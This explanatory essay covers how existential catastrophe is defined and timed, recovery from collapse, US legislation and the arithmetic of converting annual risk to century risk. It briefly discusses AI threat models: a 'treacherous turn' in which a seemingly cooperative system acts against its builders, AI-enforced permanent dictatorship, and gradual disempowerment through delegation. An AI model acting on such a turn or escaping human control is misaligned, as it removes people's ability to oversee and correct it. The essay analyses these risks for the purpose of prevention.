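# Timescales of existential and civilisational catastrophe, and how near-term AI changes them

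## What an existential catastrophe is and why its timescale matters

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and researchers now apply it chiefly to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually state the probability of a catastrophe for the coming century, but measure the loss over a far longer period, often the whole time the Earth will stay habitable. The time available to prevent a catastrophe ends when it becomes irreversible. Understanding how these periods relate has become urgent because some researchers think AI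 could cause a catastrophe within the lifetimes of people alive today.

### The main terms

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. In all three, humanity loses its potential, which Ord explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020) as the value of the best futures that people could still realistically reach. Extinction leaves only a future without humans, and the other two forms leave a few poor futures. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example of the dystopian form, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and most later people live badly under it.

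A global catastrophe is a disaster that does great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Definitions differ widely in how many deaths they require. Ord mentions a threshold of one tenth of all people dying in a single disaster, and thinks the Black Death may have met it, because it killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reserve the term for events that kill at least five billion people, which no event in history has done.

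Civilisational collapse is the loss of large-scale social order, industry and knowledge across the world. A nuclear war might cause it. Smoke from burning cities could rise above the rain clouds, darken the sky for years and ruin harvests even in countries far from the fighting, although some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe. If the survivors rebuilt, even after many millennia, Shulman and Thornley would not call the war an existential catastrophe. If nobody ever rebuilt, they would. (How long damage must last before it counts as permanent is itself a matter of dispute.)

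Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In a reply to Scott Alexander's essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill reserves the term "strong longtermism" for the claim that it is *the* key priority. Alexander gives an example of how such a view can change a decision. Suppose a government could either lift one billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people now alive. A longtermist would remove the risk of war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing.

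Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, such as drafting contracts, designing experiments and keeping a company's accounts. Definitions also vary in how much they require. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey that asked machine learning researchers about a demanding version, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field, including science, strategy and persuasion, as chess programs already are in chess.

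### The argument from the long-term future

The usual case for preventing existential catastrophes starts from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population of roughly eight billion, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the war that kills everyone would kill another 80 million, so the first difference is almost a hundred times larger if only deaths count. But the deaths of those last 80 million would also prevent all the history that could have followed. Civilisation is only a few thousand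 years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

The comparison depends on the survivors of the 99% war recovering. If they never recovered, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

Bostrom (2012) turned Parfit's comparison into a calculation of expected value in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper for the 2013 volume of *Global Policy*. Such a calculation weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. If the Earth can support one billion people at a time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.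 Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, then has an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people for certain.

That is Bostrom's cautious figure. He estimates at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life if people settle other star systems, and 10⁵⁴ years of experience if future minds run mostly on computers. He concludes that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He concedes that this way of adding up value has unsolved problems with infinite quantities and extremely small chances.

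Ord restates the case for general readers and relies less on multiplying enormous populations by tiny probabilities. He told the Future of Life Institute that this version of the argument always struck him as "a bit like a trick". He could not find the faulty step but still did not feel convinced. Our species is about 200,000 years old, while a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. If humans lasted as long as the Earth stays habitable, there would be time for trillions of lives. Ord argues that since the first atomic bomb, humans may have had the power to destroy that future themselves.

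Ord argues that preventing an existential catastrophe falls to the people alive before it, even though people in later centuries will probably be richer and more capable, because the catastrophe is irrevocable and nobody who comes afterwards can repair it. He also gives other reasons for preventing it, including duties to the earlier generations who built up the present world. He grants that the most obvious reasons concern the people whom the catastrophe would kill, but the long-term future still moves him most.

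In each version, the probability of catastrophe covers roughly the next hundred years, but nearly everything at stake lies far beyond them. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20% for this century are fairly typical, and Ord puts the figure for the next hundred years at one in six. On Bostrom's cautious count, the eight billion people now alive are less than one millionth of the lives at stake, and a century is one ten-millionth of the billion habitable years ahead.

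Greaves notes that this makes "catastrophe" an odd word to use. When people call the Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe, they are thinking of the deaths during the event itself. Judging human extinction the same way, by the harm done while it was happening, would miss most of what makes it existential. Ord gives a limiting case in which everyone painlessly disappears at the end of a natural lifespan and nobody follows them. No living person would lose a day of life, but it would still be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

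An argument with its weight so far in the future needs strong assumptions about value. Nick Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, reduces them to four questions:

- Is it important that people exist in the future?
- If so, does each additional period of flourishing add less than the one before?
- Should we discount future benefits?
- Should we maximise expected value in one-shot gambles with low probabilities and high stakes?

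Beckstead answers yes, no, no and yes, which would probably make preventing existential catastrophe the most urgent global priority. Reasonable people could answer differently. Greaves points out that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, which gives little or no weight to creating new people. Someone who cares far more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness may not think extinction is bad at all, but still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe.

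AI adds a complication because it might leave successors behind. Greaves argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, provided that the newcomers are also intelligent and sentient. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues against Bostrom that AI systems replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical loss. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the successors would be like. Ord would accept them as heirs only if they could fulfil humanity's potential, and he counts replacement by something of little value as a failure.

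### Three questions about time

Calling a risk "short-term" or "long-term" conflates three separate questions: when the event begins, how long its damage lasts, and how much time people have to respond. The answers can differ widely, as they do for an engineered pandemic and slow climate damage.

How soon a catastrophe could begin and how much time people would have to respond do not determine how long the damage would last. Somebody could release an engineered pathogen next year, by accident or on purpose, and health authorities might have only weeks to contain it. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people and European civilisation did not collapse, so even a terrible pandemic might be a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers. A pandemic with no survivors could begin just as soon and spread just as fast, but the damage would be permanent.

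Climate change is already under way, and people have had decades of warning, but its worst effects could last as long as humanity does. In one of Greaves's examples, extreme warming permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Because climate change is slow, the catastrophe is also hard to date. Convergence Analysis quotes a passage in which Ord's main worry is that people now might make a disaster after this century almost unavoidable. He therefore dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come well before anyone sees the worst of the damage.

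For AI, the time to respond is especially uncertain. Some researchers fear a "treacherous turn", in which a system that had seemed cooperative abruptly acts against the people who built it, leaving them almost no time to react. Others expect a more gradual failure. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), has written that there may be no single point at which people agree things have gone wrong. Either kind of failure could end in a permanent loss of human control.

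The distinction also clears up a misunderstanding about longtermists, who may care about the distant future and still fund work on events expected soon. Alexander observed in 2022 that the average longtermist-funded pandemic project aimed to prevent outbreaks in the next ten to thirty years.

### A danger within present lifetimes

Alexander concluded from this that if AI could bring catastrophe within years or decades, it endangers people now alive, and the appeal to the far future may be unnecessary. He cited a forecast that gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052, and warned readers under about fifty that it might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought that first asking those readers whether they value people in the year 30,000 as much as themselves would needlessly raise a contested philosophical question. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar view by considering public policy.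 They argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument, because many citizens reject its premise and because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention than governments now undertake, even if future generations do not matter at all.

MacAskill considers this agreement between near-term and long-term reasons fragile, because AI progress might slow, people who care mainly about their own generation might decide that the benefits of advanced AI are worth the risk, and a campaign about survival could neglect the danger that humans keep control of AI and use it to lock in bad values. Someone who counts only the living also has reason to spend much less on safety, since they see about eight billion lives at stake, compared with Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

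## How long the damage must last to count

A disaster that leaves survivors is existential only if the damage is permanent, and people living through one cannot tell whether it is. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove. This is an example of lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes so stable that later people cannot change it. Greaves calls this case "Secret lock-in" and uses it to test definitions of existential catastrophe. Under one definition the takeover never counts as an existential catastrophe, and under another nobody could be sure whether it was one until the end of human history.

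### Four definitions

The simplest definition covers extinction alone. Greaves adds the word "premature", because physics will eventually make the universe uninhabitable, and nobody could prevent extinction then. Extinction is permanent, so this definition doesn't need to specify how long the damage must last. But it leaves out the dictatorship, however long it lasts, and a nuclear war whose survivors live by subsistence farming for the rest of human history.

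To include such cases, one could define an existential catastrophe as any event that, looking back from the end of history, caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that fraction against immediate, painless extinction, which would lose all of it. By this definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe if the dictatorship lasts until humans die out, but not if rebels bring it down after forty years. Nobody alive at the takeover could be certain which would happen, but they could still say that it carried a high existential risk, because that depends only on how probable the catastrophe is.

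Judging by results also means that a kind act could count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes whom the stranger meets, and so perhaps which children are born, and a century later one of those children's descendants might seize the world. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the outcome and refusing to help might just as easily have led to it.

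She prefers to judge an event by the evidence available beforehand, using expected value. The test compares the future as it looked before the event, the future supposing that the event happens, and the future supposing immediate, painless extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if

value before − value given the event > α × (value before − value given extinction)

where every value is an expected value and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

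The choice of threshold matters in another of her cases, a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the expected value of the future before the takeover is 100, suppose for illustration that a permanent dictatorship is worth 5 and a successful revolt would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of the expected value, so it counts at either threshold. If the chance of revolt is higher, the result can depend on the threshold. At 90%, the takeover no longer counts once that chance passes about 5%, while at 50% it counts until the chance reaches about 47%.

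Even if the revolt succeeded, Greaves would keep the verdict. She would call the revolt an "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

The date of the catastrophe also needs care. Suppose the resistance finds out, twenty years on, that nobody can ever remove the regime. If "given the event" meant updating on the news of it, this discovery would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore asks what an event would bring about, using an operation that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Finding out about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the catastrophe keeps its original date. But once everybody knows about the takeover, supposing that it happened changes no probabilities, so it seems to stop being a catastrophe. To fix this, she suggests going back to the evidence that people had before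 it happened.

Bostrom and Ord work with humanity's potential instead. If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, then the dictatorship with a 1% chance of revolt has destroyed none of it, because the best future is still possible. Taken literally, this definition implies that extinction destroys none either, since an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation could put every human back. Ord avoids this result by counting only futures that people could realistically reach. But "realistically" is a judgement about probability, and Greaves concludes that one might as well use expected value openly. She also rejects a version that Ord has considered, in which potential is the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course. Humanity does not follow that course in a locked-in dictatorship, so this version would leave out a case that it should include.

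### Permanent and nearly permanent

Bostrom's definition includes the word "permanent", and Ord makes clear that he intends the same condition. Like Shulman and Thornley, they would therefore not count a collapse from which people recovered after 10,000 years, although some 400 generations would live through it. Torres (2015) pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that even damage that severely crippled civilisation for millions or billions of years would not count if civilisation then recovered.

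One can answer Torres with an expected-value definition, which measures how much of the future is lost and so doesn't need the word "permanent". Bostrom cautiously assumes a billion more years on Earth. On that assumption, if every year is worth the same and recovery restores everything, a collapse of 900 million years would mean losing 90% of the future, which is existential or so close that the difference doesn't matter. A collapse of a million years would mean losing 0.1%, and one of 10,000 years 0.001%. Many people will find it strange to treat a million years of hardship as such a small loss, but this follows from comparing it with a billion years.

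Greaves nevertheless puts permanence back into her preferred definition because she would rather exclude an imaginary case that is very unlike the dangers researchers study. In it, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction.

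In a footnote she describes one sense of "permanent", in which most of the value of the future from any later date onwards must still be missing at that date. A catastrophe from which civilisation recovered after 900 million years would not meet this condition, because the remaining future would be intact. The exclusion therefore leaves her definition open to Torres's objection as well, unless "permanent" refers to what people had reason to expect at the start. That reading fits better with her treatment of the successful revolt, but it means that a catastrophe can count as permanent and still end.

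The difference between a collapse that lasts a million years and one that lasts for ever matters little to someone deciding what to prevent. Nobody could tell the two apart in advance, and the case for preventing either would be much the same.

### Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

The chance of recovery matters far more than how long it would take. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US government by the research organisation RAND, describes two ways a collapse could lead to extinction. The survivors might be unable to fend off a later danger, such as an asteroid, or they might still possess nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens. If a 10,000-year collapse carried even a 1% chance of ending in extinction, the expected loss from that chance would be a thousand times the loss from the 10,000 years themselves.

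Most of the disasters people fear raise this question. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought every risk they knew of, except possibly advanced AI, was much less likely to cause extinction than a lesser global catastrophe. If that is right, a typical nuclear war or pandemic would leave survivors, and whether it counted as existential would depend on what they managed to rebuild.

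There is little evidence on whether humanity could recover from a collapse. Willis and colleagues call the processes of recovery "poorly understood", but note that Bostrom and Ord, among others, have argued that humanity could recover. Many past societies fell apart, and others later rose in the same places. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the use of writing for roughly four centuries, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Medieval Europe went through the Black Death without collapsing.

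These examples are only partly reassuring. The Greeks had literate neighbours to learn from, and after a worldwide collapse there would be none. Most people in the ancient world also lived by farming with hand tools and animals, and many could carry on when their state disappeared. A modern city depends on diesel, fertiliser, electricity and refrigerated lorries, and few of its residents could feed themselves for a season.

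Regaining industry is a further step, and there is even less historical evidence about it. Open Philanthropy's staff member observed that the scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries has no historical parallel. Industrial civilisation has therefore arisen only once, and no society has yet lost it completely and rebuilt it. Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists, including libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that it can be done, but earlier generations would already have burned much of the most accessible coal and oil.

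Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so even if survivors took as long to rebuild as people took the first time, they would use a tiny part of the time the Earth will stay habitable. This makes it hard to argue that a collapse would be permanent merely because it was severe. It does not show that recovery is likely, since we can infer little about the odds of a second success from the first.

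*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A collapse might last for centuries and remain recoverable throughout, so failure to rebuild by a particular date does not prove that nobody ever will. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would keep the survivors from reorganising, and a description of the initial destruction does not explain that. Recovery would only require people to regain the capacities needed for a viable future, not to restore today's institutions and technology.

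### Definitions in law and policy

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", so the definition does not depend on whether civilisation could recover. The Act's other category, global catastrophic risk, covers anything else that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", which would include a permanent world dictatorship. Congress set no minimum death toll or duration for that category.

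The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a report at least every ten years, with experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. These periods restrict when a catastrophe must begin to be counted, but not how long its damage must last. A 30-year estimate made in 2023 would include a takeover in 2050, whether the regime lasted five years or for ever. A slow loss of control that became irreversible only in 2060 would fall outside the period, even if its causes were already at work in 2030.

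The U.S. Congress also broadened the definition of a threat to include less severe damage. One version of the bill covered threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or lead to human extinction. The enacted definition omits extinction and includes threats that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Engineers might repair such damage within a few years.

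Willis and colleagues wrote the RAND assessment in response to this Act. They reviewed published research on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and they interpreted the legal definitions broadly. They note that even "extinction" has more than one meaning, since some researchers apply it to a population that has fallen below 5,000. They count harm to well-being and institutional stability as well as deaths.

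This wider reading can change which dangers seem serious. Greaves gives the example of warming that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support. This would be an existential catastrophe under her definition if the fall were large enough, but it could be at most a global catastrophe under the Act's wording.

Death tolls are easier to apply. Willis and colleagues quote a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 meets this threshold, as do several wars and famines. Taken literally, the threshold also covers cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million. It works only if the disaster must also be new and sudden, but that condition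 excludes slow disasters, such as the gradual social damage from climate change. Willis and colleagues therefore combine the threshold with other measures.

For a cost-benefit argument about prevention, Shulman and Thornley use a threshold of five billion deaths, 500 times the threshold of 10 million. Neither threshold measures how long the damage lasts. A war that killed five billion people would meet both even if the survivors rebuilt within a century. A world dictatorship that killed few people might meet neither, however long it lasted, unless someone valued its damage at $10 trillion, which would meet the lower threshold.

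### Catastrophes that start soon and last

If advanced AI arrives as soon as some forecasters expect, it could begin a catastrophe within decades, and the damage could outlast any regime or dark age in history. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. A regime that ruled the whole world would face no foreign power. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and informers, the regime would also depend much less on people who might change their minds. Its founders could leave those systems enforcing the same rules after their deaths.

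Secret lock-in assumes that all this would work for ever. That is a strong assumption, because the machines would have to maintain themselves, resist tampering and cope with events their makers never foresaw. The regime might fail after 500 years because of an unnoticed flaw, but until then its subjects would have no way of telling it apart from a permanent one.

A takeover happens at an identifiable time, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people could also lose control without any takeover or disaster. They therefore treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints. Besides extinction and irreversible collapse, these include what they call permanent human disempowerment, in which people might still be numerous, healthy and rich but have lost all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it.

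Delegation could bring this about. A finance ministry might let AI systems draft its budget because they do it well, later let them settle the budget, and eventually employ nobody who could do the work without them. Each step might be sensible at the time. If the same thing happened in courts, banks, newsrooms and armies, people might keep voting but find that the winners could change very little. No single decision would have been the catastrophe, and the last chance to reverse course might pass without anyone noticing.

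Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not show that an existential loss has occurred. People constantly hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back. The loss becomes existential only when that power is gone permanently and the loss is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future. Whether it is that extensive depends partly on a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose. For example, a society that could overrule its AI systems on everything except the design of its power grid would not obviously have lost its future.

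Willis and colleagues also suggest that building AI into critical infrastructure could lead to collapse through harms that accumulate over a long period. They count such cases as global catastrophes, although this fits poorly with their definition of collapse as a "relatively rapid" process. To improve response and recovery after nuclear war, they propose stockpiles of food and medicine. For AI, they mark the response and recovery category "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

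Slow catastrophes also change the way one has to add up the risk. A forecaster might estimate the chance of a sudden AI disaster on the scale of civilisation and then ask how often humanity would fail to come back from it. Sienicki and Sienicki show that this leaves something out. Writing *Q* for the chance that humanity avoids every existential endpoint after such a disaster, the full sum is

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential catastrophe without a disaster)

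Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% and *Q* is 80%, so the first term is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually lose control for good without any disaster, the total is 5%, and a forecaster who considered only disasters would miss more than half of it. These numbers are invented. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, and the formula cannot show that either route is likely.

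They also warn against calculating *Q* by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because the three are not independent. A disaster that destroyed most institutions might make all three more likely. Estimates for different periods, such as a 95% chance of avoiding disempowerment until 2050 and a 95% chance of avoiding extinction until 2200, cannot be combined either.

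### Three invented cases

The table below applies the definitions to three cases. In the first, a pandemic kills 60% of the world's eight billion people, or 4.8 billion, and civilisation recovers fully after 300 years. In the second, an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world and makes life miserable for most people. Based on the evidence at the time of the takeover, there is only a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it, but it falls after 500 years. In the third, people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems for 50 years, until they have no influence left and no way to get it back, though they still live comfortably. Whether this third case meets the definitions based on value depends on what the AI systems do with the future, since a civilisation that people no longer control might still be a good one.

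| Definition | Pandemic, recovery in 300 years | Dictatorship, falls after 500 years | 50-year slide into powerlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction (and existential risk in US law) | No | No | No |
| Most of the future's value lost, judged afterwards | No | No | Only if the AI-run future is poor |
| Most expected value lost, judged at the time | Only if recovery looked very unlikely | Yes | Only if the AI-run future looks poor |
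| Best possible future lost | No | No, revolt was always possible | Only if every remaining future is poor |
| Permanent extinction, collapse or disempowerment | No | No | Yes |
| Global catastrophe in US law | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as there is no single event |
| Global catastrophe with at least five billion deaths | No, by 200 million | Only if the regime kills that many | No |

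## Turning a risk per year into a risk per century

A one-in-six chance of catastrophe is far worse over a decade than over a century. Published estimates cover periods from one year to a thousand, so they have to be converted to the same period before they can be compared. The conversion is easy if the risk stays the same from year to year, which is a tolerable approximation for nuclear weapons but a poor one for AI.

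### The arithmetic of a constant risk

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If the hazard rate *h* never changes, the chance of surviving *T* years is

chance of survival = (1 − *h*)^*T*

because humanity has to get through the first year, then the second, and so on. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years leaves a five-in-six chance of survival, so (1 − *h*)^100 = 5/6. That makes *h* about 0.18%, or one in 550 each year.

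The same rate gives a risk of 1.8% over ten years and 5.3% over thirty. If the rate never changed, the chance of survival would fall to one half after about 380 years and to 16% after a thousand. Ord estimated the risk only for the next hundred years and did not assume that the rate would stay constant after that.

Adding up the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival is nearly right over short periods but badly wrong over long ones. A risk of one in six per century would add up to 100% over six centuries. The correct figure is 67%, because the risk in each later century matters only if humanity survives that long.

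### The natural rate of extinction

For most of human history the hazard rate must have been much lower than 0.18% a year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how much lower, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. It uses this track record because there are no past human extinctions to count, and a list of known natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, might leave out unknown ones.

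With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of lasting *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*), which is almost the same as the formula above when μ is small. If μ were one in 14,000, a species would have a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the natural rate is lower. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, and they think the natural rate is probably below this too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, tightens the second bound to one in 870,000.

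These probabilities each assume a particular yearly rate. If the rate were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving so long would be one in ten. The chance that the rate is that high is a different probability, which also depends on how plausible different rates seemed before anyone looked at the fossils.

Ord's 0.18% a year is nearly 160 times the one-in-87,000 bound. The comparison is rough, because his figure includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Still, if our ancestors had faced his rate for 200,000 years, their chance of surviving would have been less than one in 10¹⁵⁸.

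The main objection is that nobody can observe their own extinction. If a species needs a very long time to develop writing, science and the ability to date fossils, anyone able to look back will find a long record of survival, whether the danger was low or their ancestors were lucky.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second random event to their model, the moment when people become able to study their own past. If that moment is equally likely to come in any year, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to arrive. Suppose that extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. Nearly every such species dies out before it has any scientists. The rare exceptions develop science unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists find only a short record of the past. The long record that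 our scientists find is therefore strong evidence against so high an extinction rate.

The objection works only if early science is virtually impossible. In the extreme case, science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, so every observer finds a survival record at least that long, and its length is no evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, a species would have about one chance in 485 million of surviving 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts such unlikely survival should also allow a small chance that science might have come early. They cite art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making decorated objects takes far less knowledge than dating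 fossils, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Better reassurance comes from events whose timing had little to do with whether humans would one day become scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. By a recent estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, more often than the one-in-87,000 bound would allow if each one wiped out humanity. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

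The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or diminished since prehistory. It excludes nuclear weapons, and it may understate the risk from natural disease, which aircraft can now spread. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If he was right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 0.03%, more than four times the most cautious bound on natural risk.

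### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom and Ord distinguish state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from transition risks, which arise once, during a change. Heavy smoking is a state risk, so a smoker can reduce the total risk by stopping sooner. A heart operation is mostly a transition risk, so performing it faster does little to make it safer.

Nuclear arsenals create a state risk. As long as thousands of warheads are ready for use, there is some chance each year of an accident, a false alarm or a crisis that gets out of hand. Researchers therefore often estimate the danger by the year. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which she derived from the forecasts of experts and others. They also cite Martin Hellman's range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for such a war growing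 out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

If the annual risk stays constant, Rodriguez's figure implies a 32% chance over a century, and Hellman's range implies 2% to 39%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, which is equivalent to about 23% over a century, again assuming a constant annual risk. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the century, and Shulman and Thornley estimate around 3%. Rodriguez's figure is about six times Ord's, although Shulman and Thornley describe Ord's as roughly in line with the others. Some of that difference may come from what each estimate counts, since a war between the United States and Russia could stop well short of full scale.

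Even for nuclear war, a constant rate is only an approximation. The danger was much greater in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, and new technology could raise it again, for example by giving one side hope of destroying the other's weapons before they are used. An average over many decades still has some meaning, because the same kind of danger keeps recurring.

Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, multiplying a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1% a year, but this average is unlikely to match the risk in any actual year, because AGI might arrive only once. If it arrived in 2040, most of the 20% might fall in the years just around then, with little before. This risk would have been close to zero throughout if AGI had not arrived by 2120.

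Treating AI as a transition risk changes the long-run arithmetic a good deal. Suppose that Ord's 10% applies once, during this century, while the rest of his one in six continues for ever at a constant rate. Humanity would then have an even chance of surviving for about 760 years, twice as long as before, although the risk for this century is exactly the same. (The pattern also affects how much it is worth paying to prevent a catastrophe now.)

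AI might not be purely a transition risk, though. If a terrorist group could use a powerful system to design a pathogen, that danger would last as long as such systems were available. And if people handed over decisions gradually, as in the slide into powerlessness that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the transition might take fifty years. A model of AI risk probably needs both a sharp rise around some uncertain date and a lower continuing risk afterwards.

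### How averages mislead

Shulman and Thornley convert a century's risk into a decade's. They combine Ord's estimates of the risks over the century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Assuming the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the combined risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% for the next decade.

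This 17% is close to Ord's one in six by coincidence. It is the risk of a global catastrophe, for which their threshold is five billion deaths. They call it a minimum because the 3% leaves out engineered pandemics that would kill billions without being existential.

Shulman and Thornley also doubt that the risk is the same in every decade. The most dangerous period for AI and engineered pandemics might be more than ten years away, and most of the nuclear risk might depend on weapons technology that nobody has developed yet. Both points suggest that 1.85% is too high for the next decade. But people may also be better prepared for these dangers later, which Shulman and Thornley think offsets at least part of this.

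How much this matters depends mainly on AI. If none of Ord's 10% risk from AI fell in the next decade and the other two risks were spread evenly, the decade's risk would be 0.8%. If all of the AI risk fell in that decade, the figure would be 10.7%. The century's total is 17% either way, so someone who knows only that total could misjudge the coming decade's risk by a factor of ten.

Averages can also hide uncertainty about the rate itself. The table below compares three invented patterns, all with a one-in-six risk in the first century. In the last, nobody knows whether the risk is one third in every century or zero, and the two are equally likely.

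| Pattern | Risk in the first 10 years | Risk in the first 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk every year for ever | 1.8% | 17% | 16% |
| One dangerous transition between years 20 and 40, otherwise safe | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Either one third in every century or zero | 2.0% | 17% | 51% |

In the uncertain case, survival is evidence that the risk is low. People who had survived a thousand years could be about 98% confident that they lived in the safe world. The estimated risk can therefore fall over time even if nobody reduces the danger.

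### The 2022 forecasting tournament

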